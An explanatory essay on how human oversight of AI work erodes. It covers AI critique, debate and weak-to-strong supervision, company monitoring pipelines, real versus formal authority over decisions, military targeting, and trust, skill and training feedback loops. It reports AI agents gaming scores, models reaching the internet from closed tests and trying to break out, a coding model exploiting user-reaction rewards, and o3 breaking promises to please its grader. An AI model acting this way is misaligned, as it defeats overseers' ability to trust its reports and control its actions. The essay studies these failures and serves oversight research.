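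One method is *critique*, in which an AI system lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real. This helps because it is often easier to confirm a fault than to find it. If the list says that the program rounds some refunds twice, Marta can check this by working through one refund by hand. But the list doesn't help her find faults it leaves out, and she may look less hard for them once she has it.

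*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. One might argue that the refund change is safe and the other that it isn't. Each tries to find the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may need to settle only one narrow point instead of the whole question. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For this to work, the judge must be able to follow the exchange about a fault, and at least one debater must know about the fault, so debate won't expose one that both debaters miss.

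The most ambitious proposal is a chain in which people supervise a model they understand fairly well, that model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each model easier to supervise, but every added step is another chance to fail. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 59% of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and measured how models of different ability performed in four games. From these results they calculated how likely oversight was to succeed at a given gap in general ability, using the best number of steps. They measured the gap in Elo points, a chess scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap,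 the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

These results are calculated from simple games in which the stronger side is trying to win. Marta's agents mostly make unintentional mistakes, and an overseer should find those more often than faults that a capable opponent has hidden. The results are more relevant to plans that rely on weaker models to supervise much stronger systems that may be working against them. A success rate of about a half, let alone one in ten, would be too low for such plans.

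A weaker supervisor also has trouble recognising good work. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake. *Weak-to-strong training* tries to get around this. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from the labels, and the researchers hope that the stronger model learns the task rather than the labelling errors. They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that the method recovers:

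(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% and a strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the method has recovered half the gap. Goel and colleagues found that the strong model gained more when its supervisor was less similar to it, presumably because the supervisor's labels contained information the strong model lacked.

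In April 2026 Anthropic gave this research problem to agents built on Claude. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. The result shows that AI can speed up oversight research when people can score that research reliably, but it doesn't provide a way for a weak model to supervise a much stronger one in real work.

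Chains can also fail because the later checkers just agree with the earlier ones. Song describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, all based on the same model. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. The test was small and had a single author, but the remedy takes little effort. Each AI reviewer can form its own view before it sees anyone else's, just as Marta does better when she looks at the problem before she sees the agent's answer.

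### What people still have to do

Someone has to choose the standard that an AI reviewer applies, and that choice can greatly affect what the reviewer finds. In Alharbi's experiment, a short instruction nearly doubled the number of errors the models found. The standard also determines what counts as a fault. An AI reviewer that looks for bugs may approve a page designed to make it very hard for customers to cancel, because the page works as intended. A computer can check some narrow standards, such as whether a formal mathematical proof is valid, without any AI judgement. For most others, the people who set the standard have to understand the work well enough to know what could go wrong.

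People also have to test the AI reviewer on cases where they already know the answer. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each combination of reviewer and model, because a reviewer may be accurate about one model's work and lenient about another's. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If Marta plants 50 faults and the reviewer catches 40, its true catch rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The rate could be lower for real faults if the planted ones are easier to spot. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

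An investigation at Anthropic shows how useful AI checking can be and how hard it is to test. In 2026 the company searched its records for cases where models had reached the internet during tests that should have been closed off. The first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found only while gathering material to share with METR. They included a fourth incident in which a model had affected outside parties. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one minute each.

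The second search found the four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were not a fully independent test.

An automated check can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged messages, so reviewers had nothing to look at. An empty record could mean that nothing was wrong or that the classifiers were off, and the company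 could have found out which by sending a harmless test message through each platform every week.

Finally, people read at least some of what the AI reviewer flags. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), quotes Anthropic's August 2026 account of how it monitors agents working inside the company. AI monitors read transcripts, further automated stages filter out common false alarms, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying cases. Researchers then read "on the order of 50 trajectories per week", each a record of an agent's steps on a task. If each takes 20 minutes, that is about 17 hours of reading a week at a company where agents write most of the code.

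Fifty cases may be enough if the filters are good, since reading thousands of false alarms would wear people out. But the AI monitors decide which 50 people see. If they rank a serious case too low, no one at Anthropic will know to overrule them. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, therefore asks companies to report how many planted test cases reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of them and a later filter keeps half of those, people see only 45%, even though the monitor scores well on its own. GovAI also notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

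Sometimes a person learns of a problem only after an AI system has dealt with it. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. This order makes sense because a person could not react in time. The person then has to find out why the model tried to break out and decide what to change, which takes more understanding than approving or rejecting a single action.

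Reading flagged cases also doesn't show what the AI reviewer misses. If it flags 50 of 1,000 changes and Marta reads all 50, she learns how many were false alarms, but any missed faults are among the other 950. If she also reads 100 of those at random and finds nothing wrong, the 950 could still plausibly contain about 25 faulty changes. She can rule out a large number of missed faults this way, but only if she can still recognise a fault when she reads one.

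## What changes when AI also decides what is to be done?

A reviewer, human or AI, can only check work that somebody has decided to do. On Marta's team, an agent now strongly influences that decision, because every Monday it ranks the projects the engineers might take on. The engineers can still turn down anything on the list, but the agent shapes their choice by drawing up the list before they approve anything. They have therefore given up some of the direction of the work as well as some of the review.

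### Choosing from a prepared list

Suppose the complaints, error logs and sales figures would support 30 projects, and the agent lists five. The engineers discuss them, pick one and turn down four. If the agent's ranking had nothing to do with what the engineers value, the project they would like best of the 30 would have only a one in six chance (5/30) of making the list. An auditor would still see a demanding team that rejects 80% of the agent's proposals.

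A good agent will do much better than that, but the engineers can't easily tell how much better. When Marta approves a faulty change, the fault is in the program, and a failed payment may reveal it. But when a project never reaches the list, there is no pull request or failed test to reveal the omission.

The agent also selects the evidence. It might report that 400 customers complained about refunds, or split the same complaints into late refunds, wrong amounts and missing emails, so that no single problem looks urgent. Marta could check every number in either version and find no mistake.

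Even the order in which options are put to a vote can decide the outcome. Suppose the six engineers are choosing between faster refunds, clearer invoices and split payments. Two rank refunds first, then invoices, then split payments. Two rank invoices first, then split payments, then refunds. The other two rank split payments first, then refunds, then invoices. In head-to-head votes, refunds beat invoices, invoices beat split payments, and split payments beat refunds, each by four to two. If the agent puts two projects to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. The engineers vote freely, but the agent settles the result by choosing the order, even if it chooses at random.

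The order of the work has a similar but slower effect. If split payments come first, the engineers may rebuild the payment records around them, and faster refunds will then take three weeks instead of one. Dropping the refunds project may then make sense, even though the team never decided against it.

### Formal and real authority

Human staff who prepare options for executives have always had this kind of influence too. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over what it does.

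In their model, a manager and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. By studying them, the manager learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*. An informed manager picks the project she prefers. An uninformed manager does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, since she could otherwise only guess or do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

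(1 − *E*) × *e*

Two sets of invented numbers show how far this can move:

| Who determines the outcome | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7 | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 60% | 10% |
| Subordinate | 28% | 85.5% |
| Nobody (no project goes ahead) | 12% | 4.5% |

The manager's formal authority is the same in both columns, and she could overrule the subordinate every time.

She may not be worse off in the second column. Let *α* be the share of the best project's value that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside the effort of studying the projects, she can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* of the best possible result. If *α* is 0.9, she gets 85% in the first column and 87% in the second, so she gains slightly by knowing less and relying on a better-informed subordinate. If *α* is 0.5, her result drops from 74% to 53%. The two columns give the same result when *α*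 is about 0.87. A manager who is rarely informed will struggle to estimate *α*, because she has to compare the subordinate's favourites with projects she has studied herself.

She also has less reason to study them, because her gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − *αe*. With *α* at 0.9, raising *e* from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts that gain by about 60%. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had a similar incentive to check less when their tool was more accurate.

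Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also increase a subordinate's real authority. A manager with many subordinates has less time to look into each one's proposals, and a manager with a short deadline investigates briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Marta's team has both problems, since each engineer runs several agents and the work on Monday's list starts that day. Sharing the responsibility may not help, because if all six engineers benefit when one of them reads the complaints, each may leave it to the others.

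### How well an AI agent fits the model

Much of the model carries over to AI. The agent has read all the complaints and the engineers haven't. They can overrule it but usually have no particular grounds to. It also chooses what to tell them, as the subordinate does in the model.

The largest difference is motivation. Human subordinates in the model investigate projects partly because they hope to get their own favourite approved, and a manager who keeps overruling them discourages them from trying. She may gain by overruling them less, and Aghion and Tirole treat the extra initiative this encourages as a main benefit of giving up control. But an AI agent can read next week's complaints just as thoroughly after Marta rejects its list. One of the best reasons for leaving a capable employee alone therefore doesn't apply to an agent, and by the model's logic people should check its proposals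 more closely than a colleague's.

An agent's proposals can differ from what the engineers would want because it misread its instructions or because its training rewarded something slightly different. Marta can guess that a colleague favours projects that lead to promotion, but the agent has no career to advance, so she has less basis for guessing which projects it favours.

The model also assumes that the manager has her own way of finding things out and that what she learns is true. If the engineers study the complaints by asking the same agent to summarise them, they will feel better informed, but *E* will hardly rise.

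An uninformed manager's veto can sometimes be useful, however. It is worthless in the basic model because every project the subordinate would propose is at least as good for the manager as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would do harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal isn't one of them. She must be able to verify the proof. Marta, for example, could refuse any project until the agent shows, with figures she can check against the bank's records, that it won't increase the number of failed payments. She still wouldn't know whether a better project was missing from the list.

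### Who picks the next step?

AI companies have begun to test how well their models choose what to do, mostly in research. At Anthropic, people still set the goals for engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. The company reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

Anthropic has tested one small piece of this judgement. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, then gave various models the work up to that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's step better 51% of the time for the best model from November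 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026.

Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong, so these results do not show that models choose better than researchers. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, though some of the other suggestions may have been as good as the researcher's choice. If one model had both this rate and the earlier one, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if researchers went wrong at over two-thirds of the moments tested.

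Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. AI judges also tend to favour work like their own, though the 20% result suggests that this judge did not simply prefer Claude's ideas.

The two rates matter for anyone who takes a model's advice. A suggestion is most useful to a researcher who is on the wrong track, but they don't know it at the time. If they always followed the model, they would avoid many detours but also abandon many good ideas. They gain from the advice only if they can tell a good next step from a bad one themselves.

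### Who picks the problem and the score?

Agents had much more freedom in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a project on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and using a server that scored their ideas. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two people who had spent seven days refining four existing methods recovered 23%. The agents took five more days but worked 800 hours in total, several times what two people can work in a week, so the two groups did not put in equal effort.

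The little direction that people gave helped the agents a lot. Each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to try reweighting the data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. But when people gave more detailed direction by prescribing a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did much worse than when they could run small experiments first and then decide what to pursue.

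People had also chosen a problem that suited automation. Success was measured by a single number, which made the task "outcome-gradable", in the words of Anthropic's technical account. Even so, some agents found ways to raise the number without solving the problem. In a set of maths tasks, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and instructed the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the weak teacher. In a coding task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the answer. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. To do that, someone had to remember that the purpose was to learn whether a weak model can teach a strong one, and that the score was only an indication of this.

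On new tasks, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, though this was an early trial of one idea with a simple scoring method. Anthropic observes that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. Whoever chooses those models and data therefore influences what the agents find.

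A later project tested whether agents benefit from human direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small AI models, including deception and a tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They also paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. On average, the agents did better than the best human idea after six hours. Starting an agent from a researcher's idea did not improve its results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

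That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. Agents that started from a human idea could drop it after a fair trial, and every agent began by surveying earlier research. Above all, people had chosen the ten faults and the tests used to measure them. The study compares ways of reaching a fixed goal and provides no evidence about whether agents would choose the right one.

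Together, the two projects suggest that agents can already take over the choice of method when people can score the result. *Automated Alignment Researchers* argues that agents may not need "research taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas will work, if they can easily try a great many. The scarce skill would then be designing a test that rewards the right thing. For Marta's team, that would mean deciding whether the agent should rank projects by complaints resolved, by revenue or by something else. An agent told to reduce complaints could score well by proposing to make the complaints form harder to find.

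### Seeing the work through the models

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's agents write little high-level planning, but how much they write is a poor measure of how much they direct the work. Marta's Monday list might be five lines long and determine a week's work for six engineers and all their agents.

People can also keep the final choice while losing their own view of the options. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. In both roles, agents supply information that people act on. Over the same year, researchers asked fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. The agents may well give faster and better answers, but a researcher who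 asks colleagues less often hears fewer opinions that don't come from a model.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this has gone a long way. His *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) warns that people in the field are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he adds that staff increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager in that position no longer has an independent way of becoming informed. Selsam also fears that models may soon slant their advice on AI safety because of preferences about how their supervisors will react or how future models will be trained.

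Selsam's statement is one insider's judgement, without measurements. Selsam also writes that coding has sped up dramatically, but that there is no clear trend yet in designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments or in deciding what to scale up and when. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since researchers can make the large decisions themselves and still rely on models for most of what they know about those decisions.

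The transfer need not be deliberate. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and intelligence for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI. The study found that as agents prove useful, their operators lose track of what the agents have done and "gradually transfer decision-making authority they never intended to give". Such interviews can show that practitioners recognise the problem, but not how common it is.

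Some people intend to hand these decisions to AI. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a guide to AI adoption, which Bodkin and colleagues quote. At the guide's fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception", though someone still has to decide what counts as an exception. Cherny said Anthropic was at the third step and "pushing toward 4".

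### Approving military targets

In military targeting, the list contains people and buildings to attack. The best-known account of a person approving such a list is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, around 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

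The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify every target independently. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's recollection, and nobody has published an average for all approvals. In both accounts a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on whether that person had any real authority.

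The United States used a different system, Palantir's Maven, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer on each target, because many work in parallel and they may have studied some targets long before the war. For example, twenty teams sharing 1,000 targets equally would have had almost half an hour for each.

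One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Its cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

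Amodei's statement is about formal authority and doesn't address what information the decision-maker had. If outdated intelligence was the cause, that person could have read the file carefully and still approved the strike, because the file described the site as it used to be. More time for each approval would then have helped only if someone had used it to check the site again.

### Software that manages employees

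Marta's agent advises managers, but in many workplaces software also directs workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are simple, such as programs that allocate shifts, so the survey doesn't show how many employees take instructions from AI.

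Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable for a decision, and a similar share could not easily follow the software's logic. A manager who doesn't know why a program keeps giving the same employee night shifts can still change the rota, but can't judge whether the change would help or hurt everyone else.

Courts have sometimes had to decide whether a manager's involvement was real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

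An agent that assigns work also influences what people learn. Suppose the agent that ranks projects for Marta's team also starts assigning the week's tasks, giving each one to whoever will finish it soonest. Marta hasn't worked on the refund code for a year, so the agent gives refund work to others, mostly other agents. Each assignment is reasonable, and she could object to any of them. But when a proposal to change the refund rules reaches the top of the Monday list, she will know less about refunds than she did a year earlier and have to rely more on the agent's account of why the change is needed.

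## How does each loss of oversight lead to the next?

When Marta knows less about refunds, she relies more on the agent's account of them, which gives her less reason to study refunds herself. This is a feedback loop, in which a change causes more of the same change. At least five such loops could weaken oversight. They involve people's trust in AI, their skill, the organisation's dependence on AI speed, the training of AI models, and the use of one model to build the next.

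Researchers have not yet shown any of the five loops running from start to finish in a real organisation. The evidence is most complete for the trust loop, because one study followed the same reviewers for months. Part of the training loop also happens in practice, since at least one company retrains its coding agent on users' reactions. For the skill, dependence and succession loops, researchers have only separate evidence for individual links, and very little for some of them.

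### When fewer recorded faults look like reliability

In the trust loop, people check less and so find fewer faults. They take this as a sign that the AI has become more reliable, so they check even less.

A simple model shows how this can mislead a careful manager. Let *e* be the share of items that are defective, *r* the share that people review, and *s* the chance that a review catches a defect. People then catch a share *rs* of all defects, which gives

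recorded defects = *ers*

escape rate = *e*(1 − *rs*)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. At first, Marta's team reviews all of the agents' work. The agents' defect rate then halves, so the managers halve the share of work that people review. Later, output rises eightfold, as code per engineer did at Anthropic, and the reviewers lose some of their skill.

| Situation | Items | *e* | *r* | *s* | Recorded defects | Escaped defects |
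|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 2% | 100% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Better agents, half the review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 4 | 6 |
| Eight times the output | 8,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 32 | 48 |
| Less skilled reviewers | 8,000 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 60 |

The agents have become twice as reliable, but they seem four times as reliable because the managers have also halved the review, and recorded defects have fallen from 1.6% to 0.4% of items. Defects that escape review have risen from 0.4% to 0.6% of items. To halve the review without letting more defects through, the managers would have needed agents with a defect rate of about 0.67%, a third of the original 2%.

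A more careful manager would divide the recorded defects by the number of items reviewed. This gives 1.6% at first and 0.8% after the change, which correctly shows that defects have halved. But when the reviewers become less skilled, this rate falls to 0.5%, although the agents are no better than before. The rate equals *es*, so it can fall either because the work improves or because the reviewers get worse.

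*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on how institutions can cope with large numbers of AI-written submissions, uses almost the same model and points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that there was little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, so most companies probably could not fill in the last column of the table for their own work.

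*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the loop operates. The study followed 400 people on GitHub as they reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often. Pull requests did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written ones in the same projects fell.

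Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their code less. Part of their evidence is that approvals rose most among the reviewers whose comments fell most. However, better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality. Stronger evidence is that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, whereas the effect of improvements to the agents should follow the date. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

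Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues found a much higher share, 84%, in a different sample. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results depend on whether researchers count the developer who gave the agent its task as an independent reviewer. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts, and less otherwise. More changes may also now get a human look while experienced reviewers look less closely.

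Some evidence supports the other links. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed the problem, so they missed defects that produced no visible error, yet they felt confident. People who miss a fault in this way have no reason to trust the agent less.

Organisations also treat a lack of corrections as a sign that AI is working well. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and cites this as evidence that Claude's code works. It counts a session as successful if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did the task without needing corrections. By that measure, success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Much of that improvement is probably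 real, but corrections would also fall if staff noticed fewer mistakes.

This loop can probably complete a cycle within months, or faster for someone who reviews agents' work all day. To break it, a team could measure *s* by planting faults and estimate *e* by checking a random sample of changes much more thoroughly than usual.

### When less practice makes checking less worthwhile

People who do less of the work themselves may become worse at checking it. Each hour of review then catches fewer faults, so review is worth less and people do less of it, which leaves them with even less practice.

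As with approval prompts, cutting review can be reasonable at every step. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, each missed fault leads to 200 hours of extra work, and a review takes one hour. If Marta catches 80% of faults, a review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 200 = 1.6 hours, so it is worth doing. If she catches only 40%, it saves 0.8 hours, less than the hour it takes. A manager who knew these numbers would cut the review, and Marta would then get even worse at catching faults.

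The evidence that AI use weakens skill is mixed for experts and somewhat stronger for people learning something new. The evidence for the rest of the loop comes mainly from practitioners' accounts. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from them by hand. In their theory, shallow review gives people fewer chances to learn, and programmers who write less code and get less feedback become weaker reviewers. They also build up "comprehension debt", a body of code that nobody understands. This debt can grow even when people review attentively if they look only at the overall design.

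Agarwal and colleagues present these claims as proposals for others to test. Their sources include companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. They also found practitioners who said that reviewing agents' code had made them better at spotting subtle bugs. If so, the loop can also strengthen oversight, because careful review builds the skill that makes later reviews worthwhile.

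The link from lost skill to less review is the least certain. An engineer who feels unsure about a change might approve it quickly, but might also take longer or ask a colleague. To test the link, a study would need to track both people's skill and how they review, but the experiments described earlier measured only skill.

This loop could erode a team's knowledge of its own program within months, but it probably takes years to erode a profession's skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do their underlying task without AI. An employer has to pay for that practice before reviews improve, so a team that judges each hour by this month's results will tend to drop it.

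### When the organisation adapts to AI speed

An organisation that relies on fast AI work makes plans around it. It promises customers earlier delivery, leaves vacancies unfilled and builds systems that depend on a new version every day. Careful human review then becomes harder to justify because it would disrupt these plans, so managers keep using AI at full speed and the organisation adapts further.

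Skipped review gets harder to make up over time, as the invented example of Marta's team from the start shows. The team needs 40 hours of review a week and does 20, so after a year it has a backlog of 1,040 hours. If six engineers each review for ten hours a week, they can handle the new changes and clear the backlog in another year. But if two engineers have left and the company has not replaced them, the other four have just enough time for the new changes and never clear the backlog. Later changes will have replaced some of the old code, which reduces the backlog, but the team may not know which parts.

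*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that when general-purpose AI takes over an analyst's reasoning, an organisation gets the full time savings it was promised only if people stop checking that reasoning closely. If a police force has already used the saved time, for instance by giving analysts more cases, it would have to take those cases away to restore the checks. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument applies less to work that a quick test can verify.

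Naito cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence of what happens when deadlines tighten. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and a smaller share of those patents were valid. The examiners still had the formal right to refuse applications, and no AI was involved.

Some people at AI companies already describe human review as impractical. The OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote about people no longer reading the code says there is "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another produced. One remark can't show whether all of OpenAI depends on AI in this way, and the company managed to restrict its models for a time in the summer of 2026.

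Naito calculates why hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. If the work that needs review grows by a share *g* each year, doubling the number of reviewers buys

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years

Work doubles in 2.6 years if it grows 30% a year, and in eight months if it grows eightfold in two years. The calculation assumes that growth is steady and that all the extra work needs the same review. If growth slows, or if much of the new work is trivial, hiring can keep up for longer.

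This loop probably takes months to years, because organisations change budgets, contracts and staffing more slowly than people change their habits. To break it, an organisation has to limit how much work arrives, or keep enough trained people and spare time to return to human review. For example, in 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a research-paper archive, stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

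### When hurried approvals become training data

Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a loop of its own. If a tired overseer approves a fluent plan without checking it, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, training rewards plans that are confident and easy to skim. The next version of the agent produces more of them, and overseers find it even easier to approve without thinking, though nobody intended this. They call the loop "potential", and their paper reviews evidence for its parts but doesn't test the loop itself.

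Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent can't complete a task and can either admit this or submit a polished change that doesn't work. Marta approves honest reports of failure 30% of the time. If she catches 80% of faulty changes, she approves only 20% of them, so training on her approvals favours honesty. If she catches only 50%, she approves the other half, and training favours the faulty change. A decline in her attention or skill can therefore affect what the next agent learns.

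Some companies already train on these reactions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described in March 2026 how it retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards depend on signals such as whether the user kept the agent's edit or sent a dissatisfied reply, and Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In Cursor's comparison, users of the retrained agent kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

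These are sensible signals if users check the edits. But a faulty edit that nobody reads also stays in the program, and nobody complains about it until something breaks. Cursor says the problem of models gaming their rewards is "especially acute" in this kind of training. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken requests to its tools, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. Cursor noticed both tricks, and it tests new versions before release. Its account shows that a model can learn to exploit users' reactions, but not that users had become less careful or that the agent had learned to hide faults from them.

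One link is that training can teach a model to aim for its grader's approval rather than for what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence for this. The researchers studied *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy either one behaves the same way, so the researchers had to make the two conflict.

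Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

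| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while how they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others.

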